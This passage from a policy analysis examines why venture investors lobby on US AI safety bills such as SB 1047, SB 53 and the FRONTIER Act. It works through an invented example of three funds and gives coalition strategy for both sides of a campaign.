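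The entrepreneurs mostly supported Democrats. They were typically at least as liberal as Democratic donors on taxes, social programmes, social issues, trade and immigration, but they were close to Republican donors on regulation. No other group in the study combined these views. Over 75% of the entrepreneurs explicitly rejected libertarianism, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*.

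The researchers ran an experiment to separate principle from self-interest. They asked some respondents whether Uber should be able to raise its prices when demand is high, and asked others whether florists should be able to do so on holidays such as Valentine's Day. About half of the general public approved in each case. Nearly all the entrepreneurs did, according to Malhotra in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (Gelfand, 2020). Technology founders don't profit from higher flower prices, so their answer probably reflects a general belief in markets.

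Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford undergraduates. Computer science students already held many of the founders' views, while biology students did not. Most of these students had no company to protect, though some may have been thinking about companies they hoped to start. Broockman and colleagues conclude that values matter in addition to financial interest, which they do not rule out.

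The survey is limited as evidence about AI safety rules. The respondents were founders and chief executives, not venture investors. The researchers emailed more than 4,200 people and about one in six replied, so those who care most about politics may be overrepresented. The questions on regulation covered subjects such as gig work and market prices, which are very different from the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a person who objects to price controls might still want safety tests for aircraft.

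Party loyalty explains investors' lobbying on AI safety rules less well than their attitudes to regulation do. Fortune (2026) describes Vinod Khosla as a vocal critic of Trump, while Marc Andreessen gave $4.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in the 2024 election, according to the Revolving Door Project. Yet both men took the same position on SB 1047.

A shared dislike of regulation could explain that agreement, as well as Andreessen Horowitz's objection to SB 53, a law that costs little to follow. It fits less well with the firm's support for a ban on charging for bank data, and it can't explain why most investors with presumably similar views do nothing. Political belief remains a serious rival to all three hypotheses in explaining investors' positions, but it explains their spending only when combined with unusual wealth or commitment.

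### Winning over founders

Venture firms compete for the best startups, and founders consider more than price. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder-Friendly?* summarises Broughman and Wansley's argument that a reputation for being on the founder's side helps a firm win deals. Fighting regulators could be part of that reputation, which competitors who free-ride on the firm's lobbying couldn't share.

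This explanation accounts for why Andreessen Horowitz campaigns so publicly. The firm has made its "Little Tech" case on a podcast, which can impress founders in a way that a private conversation with a legislator wouldn't, even if the conversation changed a bill. Broockman and colleagues' survey suggests that the message would appeal to most founders.

But the same motive should have led Menlo and Lightspeed to support SB 53, since the founders of their most valuable company wanted it. They may have helped in private, or decided that public support would put off the many founders who dislike regulation. Sequoia is also hard to explain this way, because it attracts sought-after companies without a similar public campaign. Nobody has measured whether Andreessen Horowitz wins more deals because of its politics. The motive plausibly explains one firm's publicity, but we can't use it to predict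 which side an investor takes unless we know what that investor's founders want.

### Size and policy staff

A firm with a policy department employs people to find bills to support or oppose. Jai Ramaswamy is a16z's chief legal and policy officer, and the firm also has Perault's AI policy team and a policy newsletter. The Revolving Door Project lists six outside lobbying firms that worked for a16z in the first quarter of 2026. A firm with two lawyers and no lobbyist might be just as opposed to rules like those in SB 53 but never read the bill.

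Money alone is clearly not enough to produce a lobbying department, since Founders Fund is also very large and reports almost no lobbying. Employing experienced lobbyists doesn't by itself determine a firm's position either, since General Catalyst has lobbyists with government experience but no known record of fighting the bills.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a firm that wants to influence AI law will hire people to do it. A study could check whether each firm had taken positions before it hired its first policy staff. For now, policy staffing explains how often a firm comments on legislation much better than it explains which side the firm takes. This comparison doesn't rule out any of the three hypotheses as an explanation of firms' positions, since a firm could have strong financial objections and nobody to write them down.

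### Access to the administration

By February 2026, senior officials considering AI policy regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The firm also has former colleagues in government, including Scott Kupor, a managing partner there for more than 16 years, who runs the federal personnel office. An investor with such access has a good reason to want the federal government, rather than California, to make the rules.

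Andreessen Horowitz attacked SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so access to the Trump administration did not create its opposition. The firm's ties to the administration may explain its enthusiasm for preemption since then and its reported influence on the December 2025 executive order. Founders Fund also has close ties to the administration but has not campaigned in the same way.

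Fear of the administration may explain some of the silence among Anthropic's backers. In early 2026, the Defense Department threatened to cut Anthropic off from the department's contractors. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to Anthropic's models going offline, Axios reported. An investor with twenty other companies, some of which sell to the government, might reasonably keep quiet about supporting safety rules. But this fear can't explain why most firms were also silent on SB 1047, which came earlier.

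### Competition with larger companies

Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech" argument may reflect a real concern, since most of the firm's AI companies are presumably far smaller than Google. That concern would also explain the firm's interest in high revenue thresholds.

The firm's own connections weaken the explanation. It owns shares in OpenAI, one of the world's most valuable private companies, and Andreessen sits on the board of Meta. Leading the Future's other major donors, OpenAI president Brockman and his wife, gave a third of its money. A campaign against incumbents would be unlikely to attract that much from them.

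Sequoia and General Catalyst also own many small companies and have not made this argument prominently. Competition may affect which clauses a firm attacks, such as a cost threshold or a rule on open models, but it doesn't predict whether the firm will fight at all. The skewed-returns hypothesis can fit the same facts, because a firm that owns both startups and giants would want to protect the giants and the startups' chance of becoming giants.

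### Innovation and China

Investors often say that safety rules would slow useful technology or help China. In its letter on SB 1047, a16z predicted that the bill would weaken America's global lead in AI. Khosla said at the US Capitol in May 2024 that winning the AI race meant economic power, and warned that China could use AI to interfere in American elections, according to OODA Loop. He has since called Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna "morons" whose warnings will stop the good that AI can do, The American Bazaar reports.

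There is little reason to doubt Khosla's sincerity about China, since he insults politicians in the party closer to his own views, which is poor lobbying. But people who worry about China support different policies. Khosla wanted to keep the leading American models from being widely available, whereas Andreessen Horowitz defends open models that anyone can download, in China or elsewhere. Anthropic shares the concern about China and favours both limits on exports of sensitive technology and a legal duty of transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

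Each view also suits the financial interests of whoever holds it. OpenAI, in which Khosla invested, makes most of its money from models it keeps on its own servers. Andreessen Horowitz has funded makers of open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. An investor could have reached these conclusions honestly and then chosen companies to match, or bought the shares first and been persuaded later. The comparison is therefore consistent with both the concentrated-holdings hypothesis and sincere belief. An investor arguing for a policy that clearly reduces the value of its largest holding would be better evidence.

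### Taking a position and paying for it

Khosla and Andreessen both own part of OpenAI and both objected to SB 1047, but only Andreessen is among the largest donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. Whatever led both to object can't explain that difference, so opposing a bill in a speech and giving millions to a super PAC need separate explanations.

Past political spending may predict new spending better than AI holdings do. Andreessen Horowitz gave $47 million to crypto super PACs for the 2024 elections, before Leading the Future existed. By the time AI became its main political concern, the firm had decided that large election gifts were worth making and had worked with the people who run such groups. None of the other seven firms is known to have a comparable record.

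Almost all of Leading the Future's money came from a few donors. Of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million and the Brockmans $25 million, according to Transformer, which left about $0.5 million from everyone else. The venture investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway also gave, NOTUS reports, but their contributions must have been much smaller. All of the group's new money in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

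One donor's portfolio could reverse the result of a statistical study of such data. Suppose a researcher has data on 50 investors, and the share of their portfolios invested in AI has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. One investor gives $50 million and the rest give nothing. If the donor's AI share is 10 points above the average, a simple regression associates each extra point with about $44,000 more in donations. If it is 10 points below, each extra point is associated with about $44,000 less.

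Researchers can reduce the problem by recording only whether each investor gave anything, so that the largest donor counts the same as any other. They should also repeat the analysis without Andreessen Horowitz. Removing it from the eight firms in the table would leave no known donor to an AI super PAC and only one opponent of the bills.

Even other investors' positions may not be independent of Andreessen Horowitz. Many venture investors attacked SB 1047, and the firm's partner Martin Casado was an especially forceful opponent. In December 2024 he said he no longer wanted investors to lead the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). If thirty investors opposed the bill because Casado persuaded them, a study that treats them as thirty separate decisions will greatly overstate how much their portfolios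 explain.

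## What the evidence means for coalition strategy

Most venture firms will probably stay out of any campaign over an AI safety rule. Six of the eight firms compared above have no known position on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Portfolio data can still help organisers decide whom to call first and which clause to discuss, whether they want to pass, amend or defeat the rule.

### Mapping the investors

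1. List the companies that the rule would bind. Use the bill's own definitions, and add companies likely to cross its threshold in the next two or three years. Note which of them already do what the rule requires.
2. Find their investors. Funding announcements name many of them. New York's ownership lists and the share reports due in February 2027 should add some official figures.
3. Estimate each investor's exposure, then the effect on its holdings. Multiply each stake by the expected percentage change in that company's value, and record a range instead of a single number.
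4. Estimate the time to exit from the fund's starting year and any planned listing. Public pension funds can help here. Fortune (2023) reported that two large Californian ones, CalPERS and CalSTRS, publish the performance of all their investments, including funds run by Sequoia and Lightspeed. It also described speculation that Andreessen Horowitz had avoided Californian pension money for that reason. If so, these records are least useful for the most politically active firm.
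5. Check past conduct. Record which clause the investor objected to, and whether it acted in its own name or only belonged to an association that took a position.
6. Sort the investors into likely allies, opponents and bystanders, and note separately whether each might sign a letter or pay for a campaign.

In the last step, a firm's own past statements and payments deserve the most weight, followed by the rule's effect on its main holding. The size of a firm's AI holdings deserves little weight on its own, because firms with large stakes in frontier developers have mostly stayed silent. Fund age deserves even less until someone has tested whether it matters. A firm with no record of statements or payments should count as a bystander, even if its AI holdings are large.

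### A reporting rule and three invented funds

Suppose a state bill requires AI developers with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to file test results twice a year. The bill applies to two developers. Developer A already does nearly all of this, and the organiser guesses that official reports will attract enough customers to raise its value by 0.2%. Developer B, worth $50 billion, does none of it and would have to spend $20 million a year to comply. If each dollar of yearly cost lowers B's value by ten dollars, B loses $200 million, or 0.4% of its value.

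| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total holdings | $3bn | $2bn | $400m |
| Stakes in bound developers | $1.2bn in A, about $300m in B | $1bn in B | None; it owns forty startups that buy models |
| Exposure to the rule | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Effect on the fund | +$1.2m | −$4m | None |
| General partners' 20% | +$240,000 | −$800,000 | None |
| Age and next exit | Ninth year; A lists next year | Fourth year; none planned | Second year; none planned |
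| Past conduct | No position on any bill | Signed a letter against outside audits | Two partners signed a startup letter against a broader bill |
| First guess | Weak ally | Opponent | Bystander that might sign an opposing letter |

Alder and Birch have the same exposure but opposite interests. Neither has much at stake, since Birch would lose 0.2% of its value and Alder would gain 0.04%. A partner's opinion of regulation could easily outweigh amounts this small.

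None of the funds has a financial reason to pay for a campaign. If $500,000 of lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, Birch would gain $200,000 on average and its general partners $40,000. Developer B would gain $10 million. An organiser on either side should therefore spend more time on Developer B's policy staff than on Birch's partners, and ask the funds for no more than signatures.

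Alder's position also depends on timing. An incident report filed a month before A's listing could lower the offer price, so Alder might support the bill only if it takes effect after the listing.

The organiser's guess about Alder could easily be wrong. Suppose B's last round raised $3 billion from ten investors, and the organiser assumed that each put in $300 million. If Alder led the round with $800 million, it would gain $2.4 million on A and lose $3.2 million on B. Its exposure would rise to 67%, making it a likely opponent instead of a likely ally. Alder would break even if its stake in B were $600 million.

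A mistake about the rule's benefits matters just as much. If the bill adds only 0.1% to A's value, Alder gains nothing even if the estimate of its holdings was right. The organiser should call Alder an ally only if the bill's effect on Alder stays positive across all plausible figures. Otherwise, it makes sense to ask Alder what it owns and what it thinks before sharing any plans with it.

### Design choices that divide or unite investors

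| Choice | What safety advocates may give up | What opponents may gain | Likely effect on investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High revenue threshold | Coverage of a small company with a dangerous model | Exemption for nearly all startups | Divides owners of large developers from everyone else |
| Phase-in period | Reports and protection in the first years | Time to prepare, or to get the law changed | Softens opposition most among funds close to an exit |
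| Fixed deadline for official decisions | Time for a thorough review | A limit on delay | Reassures funds that are short of time |
| Liability limit | Compensation for victims and some deterrence | Predictable costs and easier insurance | Unites owners of frontier developers in support |
| Standard forms | Information that the form doesn't ask for | Lower costs and clearer duties | Few investors have a reason to object |
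| One national rule | Stricter state laws, present and future | One set of duties instead of many | Unites investors, if the national rule is mild |

The California Legislature gave its reason for a high threshold in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which mention the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A low threshold would unite investors against a bill. Suppose the invented rule also covered ten of Cedar's startups, at a cost of $200,000 a year each. Each startup would lose $2 million of value, and Cedar, which owns a tenth of each, would lose $2 million in total. This is 0.5% of its holdings, a larger proportion than Birch loses.

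Delaying a cost by two years reduces its present value by 31% for an investor with a 20% discount rate. At the 43% rate implied by discounted sales of old funds, the reduction is 51%, so a phase-in is worth the most to funds under the most time pressure. Safety advocates lose two years of reports, and they lose more if opponents use the time to weaken the law. The European Union's AI Act was still taking effect in stages when the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify it. The software trade group BSA and other industry associations welcomed the proposal.

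Deadlines for officials matter only for rules that make developers wait for permission. A one-year wait would cost Birch about $167 million on its stake in B at a 20% discount rate, while a 30-day limit would cut the cost to about $15 million. What happens if officials miss the deadline matters more, because if the model can then launch, an understaffed agency may let it through without reading the file.

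A liability limit is the most damaging concession. Suppose B has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $20 billion of damage, so its expected liability is $20 million a year. A $2 billion cap would cut that to $2 million and leave victims or taxpayers with the other $18 million. The cap would save B almost as much as the reporting rule costs it, so B might accept the two together. Safety advocates would then get incident reports in exchange for weakening a developer's reason to prevent incidents.

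Standard reporting forms are the easiest compromise. The Kiowa County Press quoted an opponent of SB 53 who complained of "vague disclosure and reporting mandates", and a good form would address that complaint. The legislature also wanted standardised reports, because it thought developers' voluntary ones were too inconsistent. A form can miss a new kind of hazard, but a section for any other hazard the developer considers serious would reduce that problem.

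### Trading state laws for a national rule

Preemption has produced both the sharpest arguments and the clearest case of a successful compromise. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would suspend state laws for three years, and critics asked Congress to reject it. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* approved of some provisions, including transparency duties for the largest developers, but refused to accept a ban on state regulation in return. It also cited the Senate's 99–1 vote against an earlier ban.

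Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official. It would also override fewer state laws than the draft. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but endorsed the revised bill, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases.

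*What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill from both camps. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The Alliance for a Better Future also praised it. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) describes that group as a conservative ally of Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen and Horowitz helped fund. The collection quotes no venture firms, and because Trahan's staff chose the quotations, it doesn't show how common such support was.

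Some safety groups wanted more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set out its remaining objections in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September, ARI and its allies told Senate leaders that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further (ARI, 2026). Such a bill would not give investors the main thing they want from a national rule.

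State officials have suggested compromises between those positions. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed a broad moratorium but would accept preemption in most areas if states could enforce effective federal standards (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). The National Governors Association wants federal rules for national risks and state rules to protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). A safety coalition could offer to give up only state rules on frontier reporting, and only once the federal replacement is working. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked for that sequence in its comments on the FRONTIER Act.

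None of this has produced a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no committee-approved AI bill had reached the House floor.

### Possible partners

No American pension fund or endowment appears to have taken a public position on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though limited partners like these are the obvious people to ask about a venture firm's politics. The best precedent is European. In February 2023, 149 investors with more than $1.6 trillion in assets asked for a stronger AI Act, according to Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing the Significant Human Rights Risks Inherent in AI, Investors Offer Recommendations* (2023). The signatories were concerned mainly with human rights and were members and allies of a group that campaigns on the subject, so they don't represent institutions in general.

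American institutional investors have pressed companies rather than legislators. Majority Action (2026) found that the largest asset managers were largely silent on AI, while pension funds in San Francisco and Vermont were adding AI oversight to their rules for voting on company directors. *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026) reported that New York State's $273 billion pension fund had asked Amazon, Meta and others to explain layoffs they had attributed to AI. Layoffs are a very different concern from catastrophic risk, but a fund that already asks for AI disclosures may be willing to support a law requiring them.

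A limited partner has the most influence before it commits money to a new fund. Leaving an existing fund is very hard because of penalties and a lack of buyers, according to an opinion piece in Institutional Investor. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre recommends that pension funds worried about military AI include human rights checks in their contracts with general partners. A pension fund could similarly ask a venture firm to disclose its lobbying on AI bills, though the most sought-after firms could refuse.

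In a letter to CalPERS, the American Federation of Teachers argued that Antonio Gracias of the investment firm Valor might have triggered a "key person" clause in an existing contract by working 80 hours a week for the federal government. Such clauses protect limited partners if an important partner stops giving the fund enough time, so they would rarely apply to a partner who only lobbies or donates.

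Insurers should want incident reports because they need data on losses to set prices. But no insurer or insurance association has a known position on the three state bills. Many insurers are instead excluding AI from ordinary liability policies, which leaves them little reason to lobby for safer models. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) and *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) both describe the spread of these exclusions.

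The startups that lose insurance coverage may have more reason to support a reporting law. Cedar's forty companies could be uninsured against the failures of a model they rent, and they would at least learn about problems if the law required the model's developer to report them.

Large developers have an insurance problem too. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, which would enforce standards and review incidents. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government help to build an AI insurance market. Allen argues that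 this would speed up AI adoption, so the proposal might appeal to investors who dislike safety arguments.

AVERI and Fathom, two nonprofits that promote independent testing, both praised the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits. But no company that sells AI testing, or venture fund that owns one, has a known position on the bills. Compulsory audits would bring these companies customers, which makes them willing allies but also exposes them to the complaint that they are lobbying for their own income. They may also prefer many easy audits to a few strict ones.

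Among frontier developers, Anthropic has done the most to support AI safety rules. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks. Organisers should still read what such an ally proposes, because a month earlier Politico had published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and safety advocates objected strongly to it.

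Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Developers could pay their own evaluators, who would need no licence. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

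The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The episode fits the earlier argument that a developer may support rules it already meets, although Anthropic may also have thought Congress would pass only a modest bill. A coalition can welcome a developer's support for reporting without letting it write the powers that would apply to its own products.

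Notion's letter in favour of SB 1047 is still the clearest case of support for a safety rule from a company that buys models. Bria AI, a smaller developer, endorsed a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Its endorsement shows that a small AI company may accept liability, but Bria builds models as well as selling products based on them.

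### Options for the opposing coalition

Opponents of a rule can use the same map. In the invented example, they would ask B for money, Birch for a public statement and Cedar for a signature, and hope Alder stays out.

A startup alliance is cheap to organise and appeals to legislators in both parties. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policies the greatest threat to startups. The alliance is most persuasive when a bill would cost startups money. If it claims that a rule with a $1 billion threshold will ruin seven-person companies, the bill's sponsor can rebut it by citing the threshold. The alliance would do better to ask for a guarantee that officials cannot lower the threshold without a new vote. Safety advocates could reasonably accept that, though it would make the law slower to cover a new kind of developer.

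Coalitions also need their members' consent, because a long membership list can lose credibility when reporters contact the members. A group that ran advertisements against the RAISE Act counted New York University, Cornell and other universities among its members. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that none of the universities replied when asked whether they knew about the campaign.

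Opponents of state AI bills would gain more from a federal standard than from defeating one bill. In January 2026, a coalition asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting framework (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). A single rule would save companies from tracking many sets of definitions, which would help even developers that support safety duties. But critics fear that Congress will suspend state laws and never agree on a replacement. The bills' opponents could address this fear by proposing that preemption end automatically if no federal duties are in force by a certain date.

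Amending a modest bill may also pay better than fighting it. If standard forms cut B's yearly cost from $20 million to $12 million, B would be worth $80 million more after the bill passed than it would be without the amendment. If the bill has a 60% chance of passing, the amendment is worth $48 million on average, nearly five times what B would gain from lowering the bill's chances by five percentage points. A developer concerned mainly with precedent might still prefer to fight, since a good reporting form makes the next state's bill easier to write.

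### Objections to focusing on investors

The evidence mostly supports the objection that voters and large technology companies may matter far more than venture firms. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from clients that lobbied on AI in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. That total includes some payments for other work, but it leaves out what companies such as Meta spent on their own lobbyists. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz reported spending about $3.5 million that year on lobbying across all subjects.

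Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. She also describes a third group of AI super PACs, which draws on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. All ten candidates those PACs targeted in the general election lost. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the spending may have changed little. A campaign with one organiser should still study developers and legislators first. Mapping investors is worth a few days when a bill is being amended, or when one firm is paying for much of the opposition.

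Concessions may not end opposition either. Andreessen Horowitz kept objecting to SB 53 after legislators added a revenue threshold. But a concession that converts no opponent may still win over undecided legislators or a governor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. Some critics do change their position when a sponsor fixes the clause they named, as Public Knowledge did when it endorsed the FRONTIER Act. An organiser can check whether an opponent might do the same by asking it to state publicly which change would make it neutral. If it won't name one, the concession should go to someone else.

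The map can also do harm if the organiser treats every argument as a cover for financial interest. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveys 18 of the firm's most controversial investments, including gambling platforms and AI companion apps, to argue that the firm shouldn't shape the rules. This argument may influence legislators, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone at the firm or a startup founder who sincerely fears losing access to open models.

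Financial interests can also mislead an organiser about an individual's views. John O'Farrell, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz from 2010 to 2025, still has large AI and crypto investments through the firm's funds. But in *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can't Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*, he criticised his former partners' politics and called for international cooperation on AI risk. An organiser who relied only on a map of holdings would have listed him as an opponent of regulation and never contacted him.
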